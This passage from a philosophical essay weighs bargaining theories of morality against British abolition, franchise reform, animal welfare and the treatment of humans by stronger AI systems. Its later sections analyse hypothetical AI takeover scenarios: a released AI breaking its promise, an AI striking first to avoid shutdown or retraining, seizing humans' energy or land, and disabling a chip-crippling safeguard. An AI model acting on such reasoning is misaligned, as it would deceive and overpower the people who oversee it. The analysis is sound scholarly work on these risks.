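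Buchanan and Powell don't think natural selection could have directly favoured a morality that includes animals. Early human groups lived off animals, so a group that gave them moral standing would have had less food and fewer skins than its neighbours. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that a wider morality is advantageous today, partly because technology gives the poor and oppressed more ways to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell answer that the harms of an unequal world fall mainly on the poor, and that exploited groups often can't make their exploiters' lives unpleasant enough to force a change. Kitcher's suggestion also doesn't explain concern for animals, which can't retaliate.

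### What the campaign against the slave trade cost

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the best historical test of the bargaining account, because its costs were large and scholars have tried to measure them. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They count an action as costly only if it harms the material interests of the acting state's citizens.

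Britain had a lot to lose. Its ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. These were the main steps:

- **1807:** Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves and banned slave imports into Britain's West Indian colonies.
- **1833:** Parliament passed an act abolishing slavery in most of the empire. According to Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*, it emancipated more than 800,000 people and gave slave-owners £20 million.
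- **1838:** The government ended "apprenticeship", a system that had forced most former slaves to go on working without pay.
- **1850:** The Royal Navy attacked slave ships in Brazilian harbours, and Brazil began to enforce its ban on imports.
- **1867:** Cuba, the last big importer, banned further imports.

The table gives Kaufmann and Pape's estimate of the losses as a yearly average for 1808–67.

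| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave-owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |
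| Published total | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95%, so the published total seems to leave out the exports to West Africa. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

People often misquote the total. The historian Alan Lester complains that supporters of a naval memorial have presented it as the cost of the patrols, which came to no more than 0.05%. Most of the rest is income that Britain might have earned by continuing to trade in slaves and exploit their labour. This counts as a sacrifice here, odd as that sounds, because a self-interested party minds losing a profit as much as spending the same amount. It is also the least certain part of the estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without abolition.

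The compensation is more certain. HM Treasury (2018) put it at about 40% of the government's spending for 1833. Anti-slavery patrols also took up over 14% of the navy's fleet at their peak, around 1850, according to research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The navy captured some 1,600 ships carrying about 150,000 people. Even so, slavers took an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850.

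### Profit and revolt as explanations

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline and that ending it suited British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up little by ending it. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) argued against this thesis, which Kaufmann and Pape regard as discredited. World sugar production reached a record in 1805, and the British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, just as Parliament was abolishing the slave trade. The decline came afterwards, with British West Indian sugar production falling by nearly 25% over the next 35 years while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

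Some historians still give economic motives a role. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, mentions West Indian decline and a belief in free labour among the forces that made abolition convenient. But the historian Howard Temperley, quoted by The Victorian Web, concluded that expanding the slave trade would have served Britain's interests best.

Kaufmann and Pape also argue against the explanation that Britain, having given up slaves itself, wanted to stop its rivals from using them. Cutting off the rivals' supply, they reply, would have raised prices for British consumers, and almost the only people to gain would have been West Indian planters, who by then had no political influence. In 1846, Parliament also began to remove the extra duties on slave-grown sugar that had protected growers in Britain's own colonies, where slavery had ended. This helped the rivals, and slave imports into Brazil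 and Cuba rose. It also shows that British concern for slaves had limits. The duties had cost consumers at least £5 million a year since 1835, and the abolitionists lost to a mass movement that demanded cheaper sugar.

Enslaved people had some power. In 1791 they rose up in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, and in 1804, after defeating Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery, they founded Haiti. Revolts like this raised K, the losses that resistance imposes on the stronger party. According to Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism*, the revolt and the fear of revolution in Britain at first set back the British campaign against the slave trade. But after 1804 Haiti was in effect Britain's ally against France, which made abolition easier to support.

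A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 had a more direct effect. Militias led by planters killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public. The next year the abolitionist Thomas Buxton warned Parliament that slavery would lead to civil war in the colonies.

Resistance therefore helps explain why Britain freed its own slaves, but it explains the patrols much less well, because a captive on a Portuguese ship bound for Brazil posed no threat to Britain. If Parliament had feared only revolts, it could have freed the slaves in British colonies and ignored those held by others.

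### Voters who cared

The campaign's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. The three largest Dissenting groups made up about 6% of adults in the mid-1830s, but after an electoral reform in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters. From 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart, so governments of both parties had good reason to keep Dissenters happy.

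Even before the reform, politicians could gain from abolition. Kaufmann and Pape argue that in 1807 the conservatives who dominated Parliament needed to show some response to public opinion, and found abolition easier to concede than votes for more people or equal rights for Catholics. In both periods the slaves benefited from the abolitionists' political strength, as Bob's dog benefited from Bob's bargaining power.

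Bargaining thus explains much of how the campaign succeeded, but not why so many voters cared. In 1789, for example, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they thought its abolition would reduce their exports to Africa. Marginal Revolution reports that Gwee and Tan studied Parliament's votes on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor behind support for keeping them.

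Most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century but did nothing about it, so Kaufmann and Pape don't think a general love of humanity explains why the Dissenters acted. They argue that the Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corruption that oppressed them at home, and feared that God would punish the whole nation for it. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen explained Britain's troubles by telling his readers to "look to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of his wrath".

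A contractarian could point out that the abolitionists had a prudential reason to act, because they believed in a God who cared about the slaves and was strong enough to punish Britain. This God plays much the same role as the outside observers in Critch's argument. But fear of punishment can't explain why the abolitionists thought God was on the slaves' side. Buchanan and Powell note that people have also used religion to defend slavery.

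The terms of emancipation show bargaining power most clearly. The owners received £20 million, while the people they had enslaved received nothing and had to keep working for them. Most abolitionists objected to the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person. It was approved largely because the upper classes, who still dominated Parliament, didn't want to set a precedent against private property. The deal resembles the scheme in which people who care about hens pay farmers to give up cages, because in both cases concern for the victims led to payments to those with power over them.

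### Why elites share the vote

The extension of the vote fits the bargaining account much better. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000) that European elites shared political power to prevent revolution. They argued that offering money wasn't enough because elites could break a promise of future redistribution once the threat had passed.

Suppose a revolution would be worth 20 units to the poor, who are organised enough to start one this year but may not be later. The rich can afford to give them 5 units a year, so a single payment wouldn't stop the revolution. Ten yearly payments would be worth more than revolting, but the poor know that the rich would have no reason to keep paying once the danger had passed. If the poor get the vote, they can keep the payments going themselves. The vote makes the promise of future payments credible, as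 a contract enforced by software made the language models' promises credible in the board game.

Events in Britain before the Reform Act of 1832 match this account fairly well. A depression began in 1829, harvests failed, and riots spread across the south of England. More riots broke out when the House of Lords blocked a reform bill in October 1831. When another bill seemed likely to fail the next spring, popular societies organised on such a scale that many people feared a revolution, and the bill became law in June.

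The act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Only about one man in seven could vote afterwards, and most of the workers who had rioted got nothing. This fits the threat-based account too, because the Whigs, who passed the act, conceded enough to split the opposition. Kaufmann and Pape describe the party's strategy as satisfying the middle class in order to isolate the radicals.

The two reforms were also connected. People who could threaten the government won the vote in 1832, and in the election that December many of them used their votes to help people who could not threaten it. In May 1833 abolitionists sent Parliament petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain.

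### Laws for animals

Animals have never organised a revolt or a petition, so their own power can't explain the laws that protect them. Buchanan and Powell note that many countries now ban blood sports and restrict experiments on animals, and that some ban research on great apes altogether. These laws passed despite opposition from people who stood to lose money. Buchanan and Powell think the best explanation is that many people came to believe they owed something to the animals.

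These gains are small beside the scale of animal farming. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, which the US law on humane slaughter doesn't cover. Barry wrote in 1989 that most of the suffering people inflict on animals in modern societies is incidental to the pursuit of profit or scientific publication, and that sympathy goes mostly to pets and animals like them. Both claims are still largely true. Judging only by how people treat most of the animals in their power, Hume's account of the weaker creatures was about right.

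People often protect animals only when they give up little by doing so, as a bargaining theorist can point out, but they may still care about animals. Suppose voters value a unit of benefit to animals at 2% of a unit to themselves. A ban on bear-baiting takes 1 unit from voters and gives bears 100, which voters value at 2, so they support it. A ban on cages takes 50 units from voters and gives hens 1,000, which voters value at only 20, so they reject it, even though it would help animals ten times as much. Voters with no concern for animals would reject both bans. The actual pattern of laws therefore suggests that people have a weak concern for animals, and even a weak concern needs an explanation.

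Another reply is that kindness to the powerless is a signal. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is strong enough to survive despite carrying it, and generosity might likewise show that a person has resources to spare. Buchanan and Powell object that the advantage in attracting a mate would have to outweigh what the generous person gives up, and would also have to explain why inclusive norms have spread. They find neither plausible.

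A signal of trustworthiness, as in Courtland's argument, seems more likely. But wanting to appear trustworthy gives people little reason to pay for better conditions in slaughterhouses that hardly anyone visits, and obeying a law that binds everyone is little evidence of a person's character. Countries can signal too. Blackburn writes that in 1807 Parliament knew the United States was likely to end slave imports and didn't want the Americans to get the moral credit. That credit was worth having only because many people already thought the slave trade was wrong.

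Concern for animals could also be a side effect of sympathy that evolved for the people around us, which films of factory farms may also trigger. Buchanan and Powell doubt that this is enough, because people felt such sympathy for tens of thousands of years before many of them took up inclusive norms, and because it often fails even among people who live close together. In the Rwandan genocide, for example, many of the killers were their victims' neighbours. Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't help the bargaining theorist, because if people protect animals out of sympathy that reaches further than their interests, they aren't doing it because of a bargain.

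### Security and surplus

Buchanan and Powell themselves suggest that human morality is flexible in a similar way to the armour of water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour uses energy and slows them down. When people grow up with signs of disease, scarcity or hostile outsiders, they tend to limit their concern to their own group. In safer and richer conditions they can extend it, though nothing guarantees that they will. Inclusive morality is therefore a *luxury good*, meaning it is likely to become widespread and stable only when people are secure and have more than they need.

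They cite evidence that racism and hostility to foreigners tend to increase in severe economic downturns, and that epidemics lead people to support harsher treatment of immigrants. They also cite the finding that people from societies with developed markets make fairer offers to strangers in the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. This finding is weak evidence of how people treat the powerless, because the stranger can punish a low offer by refusing it.

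British abolition fits the theory only in part. Parliament repeatedly rejected abolition bills between 1793 and 1805, while it feared revolution and invasion, and it abolished the slave trade soon after the victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had made the country safer. But emancipation followed a depression, poor harvests and riots. This insecurity seems to have helped, because it brought people who cared about the slaves closer to power. Prosperity can also increase what people take from the powerless. Richer consumers bought more sugar in the eighteenth century and buy more meat today.

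If inclusion depends on favourable conditions, a group can lose it when conditions worsen. Buchanan and Powell add that it is enough for others to believe that the group threatens them, even if conditions have not worsened. A manual in Nazi Germany told teachers to teach the Golden Rule but to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades".

Competition could remove both security and surplus. The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that wealth, health and peace have made people unusually able to indulge their moral preferences, and that the stronger pressures of capitalism will eventually restrain these preferences. He largely welcomes this, because he thinks cultures that drift away from what helps them survive will collapse.

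How soon this happened would depend on how far a competitor could fall behind and still survive. Suppose two societies start out equally rich, but one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2.9% because it spends something on the powerless. After a century the second is about 91% as rich as the first, and after a thousand years about 38% as rich. The generous society can carry on indefinitely if neither can conquer the other, but it might not last the century if even a slightly richer rival could destroy it.

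Nineteenth-century Britain could absorb large economic losses. Its share of world sugar production fell from 55% to 15% by 1850 without endangering the country. Yet even Britain reduced its anti-slavery squadron when it needed the ships elsewhere. Lester quotes the historian David Eltis, who found that the squadron shrank sharply at the start of the Opium War and again during the Crimean War.

Competitors can reduce this pressure by accepting the same restraint, so that none of them loses business to a less scrupulous rival. Britain tried to arrange this for the slave trade with treaties that let each country's navy search the other's ships. The other powers resisted, and slavers switched to whichever flag still protected them. The effort took sixty years, even though Britain had by far the world's strongest navy.

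## Humans beside stronger AI systems, and digital minds with nothing to sell

Humans could be the weaker party too, if AI systems become better than people at nearly everything. If duties come only from bargaining, what those systems owe us will depend on what we can offer them or threaten them with.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has warned against relying on contractarian theories for reassurance about how stronger AI systems would treat humans. Gauthier was trying to derive a fairly conventional liberal morality from self-interest, and this aim may have shaped his results. The Lockean proviso, for example, hardly appears in game theory written for other purposes. Carlsmith worries that people hoping for a similar result will expect AI systems to become cooperative liberals once they are clever enough. Such systems might instead treat us as Big treats Little, whom he burns alive for one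 extra happy day.

Gauthier's argument also depends on people being able to judge one another's dispositions. An AI system that could read humans much better than they could read it would have little reason to become a constrained maximiser in its dealings with them.

### Bargains that only one side can check

Some advanced agents might cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, as two FairBots do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this ability gives them no reason to share with those who have nothing to trade. Such agents cooperate to get more of what they want, and this works only if the other side's choice depends on theirs.

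Suppose humans have built an AI that wants only paperclips and have locked it in a secure computer. They offer to release it if it will later give them half of everything it controls. They study its code, which they only partly understand, and decide there is a 50% chance that it would keep the bargain. The bargain is therefore worth a quarter of everything to them on average, and they have no better option, so they release the AI. But they would also have released a system that was going to cheat, because it would have looked the same to them. The AI therefore gets twice as much by breaking the bargain as by keeping it. The humans are in the position of CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever the other program does.

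Soares allows that the bargain could work if humans understood the AI well enough to tell whether it would share, and released it only if it would. But he suspects that anyone who understood a mind that well could instead build one that wanted to help them. His argument is strong against a single unenforceable promise, but weaker against continuing relationships in which humans have something new to offer every day.

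### Rights that could make peace pay

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes creating such a relationship by law. At present an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner. A capable system that expected this would have a reason to strike first. The owner gets most of the benefit of shutting the system down, but much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

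The table gives the payoffs in their model, with the AI's payoff first. Attacking means permanently disabling the other side, which for humans includes shutting down or retraining the AI.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects to lose everything. A contract not to fight would not help either, since the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it.

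Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades that courts can enforce, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

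They leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. That is true only if both sides are patient enough. If w is the weight of the next trade compared with this one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − w), which is more than 5,000 only when w is above 0.9994. If w is lower, no number of trades is enough. With a trade every day, each side must value a point next year at about 80% of a point today, which seems achievable. With one trade a year, each side would have to value a point next year almost as much as a point today.

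War also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that thinks the other will attack immediately with probability p can expect 6,000(1 − p) from trading and 5,000(1 − p) + 1,000p from attacking. Trading is better only if p is below 1/2. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 5/6. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because the sacrifice would be a believable sign that humans intend to trade.

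According to *From Conflict to Coexistence*, hardly anyone else has formally modelled conflict between humans and advanced AI. The payoffs in such models are only illustrative, so the best evidence comes from trade between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

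These groups did not differ in ability as much as humans and advanced AI might, and trade has not always protected weaker groups. Salib and Goldstein themselves mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly being Jewish. The seizures damaged Portugal's trade, but the Inquisition kept the wealth while others bore much of the loss.

The proposal is meant for AI systems that could threaten humans but not easily defeat them. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to a system that could win easily and needed nothing from humans. A weaker system might use its earnings to reach that point, so they would attach duties to the rights, such as a duty not to improve itself without human oversight. Their case therefore depends on how long humans remain useful trading partners or hard to defeat.

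### What human labour is worth

An AI that is better than humans at everything might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Suppose it could spend an hour of computing time repairing a server, or use that hour to find primes worth 100 units to it. Even if a human needs ten hours for the same repair, the AI gains by hiring the human for less than 100 units. The human has a *comparative advantage* in repairs, which means the human gives up less by doing them than the AI would. If the AI gets better at finding primes, its time becomes more valuable and it may be willing to pay even more for repairs.

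This calculation compares hiring humans with leaving them alone, but a self-interested AI would also consider taking what they live on. Suppose a human's labour is worth 2 units a day to the AI, and the land and energy that sustain the human would yield 50 a day if the AI used them. In the notation used for conquest, C is 2 and F is 50, so for a single day's use, trade beats seizure only if K, the cost of seizing the land and energy, is more than 48. If the AI can seize the land once and keep it, K has to exceed 48 for every day the AI expects to use it, or about 17,500 for one year.

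Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short only of chips can offer people food and energy in trade. But an AI short of energy would do best to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, perhaps with fusion reactors, and run short of chips instead.

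That is possible, but the same AI might also learn to make chips cheaply. If an hour of its computing time were then worth only 5 units, it would pay at most 5 for a repair that takes a human ten hours. The human would still have a comparative advantage, but 5 units might not buy enough food to live on.

Humans could also try to reduce what an AI would gain from seizure. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning, it could expect to get 79.2% by fighting, so it would accept any settlement that left humans with less than 20.8%. If it learned to fight while destroying only 1%, it could expect about 98% and would leave humans at most about 2%. Salib and Goldstein suggest building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose. This would give humans some threat advantage,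 but the AI would have a strong reason to disable the system first.

### Whether AI systems would trade with us

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as clearing pipes and driving off other insects. She is replying to a remark people often use to dismiss the hope of trade between humans and stronger AI systems, that we don't trade with ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 of food a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, which would probably cost more with human cleaners. We can't take most of this work by force, and we don't trade for it because we have no way of telling ants what we want or what we would give in return.

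AI systems will be able to talk to us. Grace points out that communication can make even an unskilled creature worth trading with. If ants understood us, we might put honey in the garden in return for them leaving the kitchen, which could be better for both sides than poison.

This is a good objection to the slogan, but communication only lets the weaker side make an offer. If the honey costs 3 units and poison costs 2, a householder who doesn't care about ants will use the poison even if they can beg him not to. Grace herself accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us.

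### Rivals, laws and precedent

Humans may get better terms if several AI systems compete. An AI with no rival can keep most of the value of a person's work, whereas rivals might bid the wage up. But they won't bid more than the work is worth to them, so competition could give a worker nearly all of the 2 units in the example but none of the 50.

Rivals might also restrain one another's theft, because an AI that took too much from the people under its control would drive them to a rival and lose their future output. Even without rivals, a patient AI might prefer a steady income. If people produce 10 units a day when they can keep half, the AI gets 5 a day, and after eight days it has as much as it would have gotten by plundering them once for 40. But this protects people only while they bring in more than the AI could produce without them. The protection is also limited, since a farmer has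 the same reason to feed a cow.

Competition can also make things worse. If five AI systems could each seize the farmland that feeds us, one that held back might just leave the land to the other four. The five systems would be in the same position as the farmers who ruined their common pasture.

AI systems that trade with one another will probably need laws of their own, and it might be simplest for those laws to protect everyone's property, including ours. If a court let one AI seize a human's land, other owners might wonder whether their own property was safe. But AI owners would have little reason to worry if the law clearly distinguished them from human owners. Human courts, for example, enforced contracts between free people for centuries while also enforcing slavery.

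An AI might still fear setting a precedent if it expected stronger systems to come after it. Suppose it owns property that brings in 10,000 units a day, and seizing a human's land would raise the chance of a later system seizing the AI's property by 1 percentage point. The expected loss is 100 units a day, more than the 48 it would gain. The AI would then have a selfish reason to support a rule that protects the weak, much like the cosmic insurance Critch describes.

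The argument holds only if the later system's behaviour depends on how earlier systems treated humans. A later system strong enough to ignore everyone else would have no reason to reward the earlier ones for their restraint. The earlier systems could also agree on a narrower rule that protects AI systems but not humans. As in Millidge's account of how values evolve, much depends on no single system becoming stronger than all the others combined.

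### Concern built in beforehand

In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observed that much work on ethical machines assumed humans would be the stronger side and could use incentives to make machines cooperate. Because a far more capable system could impose its own preferences, they concluded that designers must make it intrinsically want the same outcomes as humanity.

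Even a fairly weak concern for humans might be enough to protect them. Suppose a day of life is worth 1,000 units to a human, and the AI gives each unit of benefit to humans 2% of the weight it gives a unit of its own. It then values the human's day at 20 units, plus 2 for the labour, so it still does better by taking the land, which is worth 50. At 5%, it values the day at 50, plus 2 for the labour, and leaves the human alone. If the AI later had so many resources that the land was worth only 5 units a day to it, 2% would be more than enough. With no concern at all, it would still take the land, unless labour and resistance made up the difference.

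How an AI treated humans would depend on which of our interests it cared about, as well as how much it cared. Many people who care about hens accept cages if the hens are fed and don't suffer too obviously. An AI with a similar concern for humans might keep us alive and healthy in conditions we would never have chosen.

Humans can try to build this concern into AI systems while they still control the computers and the systems still depend on them for chips and electricity. This uses their bargaining power, but the AI's concern would have to protect them once that power was gone. A company that spent time on this would risk falling behind one that didn't, so companies may need to agree on a common standard.

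### Digital minds with nothing to sell

Suppose humans are the stronger side, and one of them owns a program that can suffer. It produces nothing anyone wants, and it can't escape or do any damage. Its owner could rent out the computer it runs on for 5 units a day. If he cares only about his own gains, he deletes the program and rents out the computer. If someone offers him 6 units a day to run painful experiments on the program, he accepts. Bargaining excludes the program for the same reason it excludes Hume's creatures.

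Digital minds can be easier to exploit than animals because their makers decide what those minds can do. Suppose a company can build two kinds of worker program, which suffer equally when overworked. One can refuse to work and would demand free computing time worth 40 units in return for working. The other can't refuse, so a self-interested company gains 40 units by building that kind instead. Farmers have bred docile animals for similar reasons, but programmers may have much finer control.

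Even productive digital minds could end up with little. Shulman and colleagues point out that anyone with the hardware can copy a program freely. If a copy of an equally good worker costs 10 units a day to run, employers have no reason to pay much more than 10, so the program can't save for when a newer model replaces it. With better pay and a right to own property, it could. Savings of 1,000 units, earning 5% a year, would pay for 50 units of computing every year after it stopped working. But a mind that had never earned anything would have no savings.

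Salib and Goldstein nevertheless advise people who worry about AI suffering to consider emphasizing it less when they argue for AI rights. Philosophers disagree about which minds matter morally, and scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. Protecting AI systems from suffering also requires sacrifices from humans and gives them nothing in return, and factory farming shows how little many people will give up to prevent animal suffering. Rights to trade would let AI systems pursue whatever is good for them, even if humans don't know what that is.

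They also find that purely protective rights would not reliably keep the peace. Suppose the law forbids owners to delete an AI but lets them make it work for them. In the first version of their model, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 from war, while humans get 3,500 if it obeys, so neither side wants to change. But if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement can last. Humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it from fighting, which would leave them with at most 2,999. Humans would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but the AI could then attack them and get 3,999.

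This is a good reason to prefer trading rights for a system that might otherwise start a war, but it doesn't apply to a program that can't fight. A right to make contracts doesn't help such a program if nobody wants what it offers. A right to sue over deliberate damage would help it more. Salib and Goldstein include that right in their proposal, but mainly because trade would be impossible if humans could destroy their trading partners at will. That reason doesn't cover a program with nothing to trade.

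### Powerful systems that feel nothing

Salib and Goldstein write that for their purposes "it does not matter at all whether AIs are moral patients", meaning beings whose interests count morally. This approach is practical because observing how a system behaves is much easier than finding out whether it is conscious. It also means that a system that feels nothing can have strong rights if it has enough to offer or could do enough harm.

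Suppose a data centre has to cut the power to one of two systems. The first feels nothing but would retaliate by damaging the operator. The second can't retaliate, and losing power would cause it great distress. A self-interested operator would cut off the second. On Scanlon's approach, a trustee could object on the second system's behalf, and the only opposing complaint would be the operator's, about its own loss.

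Salib and Goldstein can accept this result because they ask which legal rights would keep humans safe. Companies have such rights too, but few people conclude that a company has moral standing. A contractarian who makes the justification claim needs the stronger conclusion that the operator owes something to the first system for its own sake and nothing to the second.

Carlsmith finds something to admire in cooperation with beings that may not be conscious. If we met aliens who could have attacked us but chose to cooperate, he would regard them as friends of a kind without first asking whether they had feelings. This is an attractive reason to respect a powerful partner that keeps its word, but it gives no reason to ignore the distress of the second system, which could never have attacked anyone and so had no chance to earn that respect.
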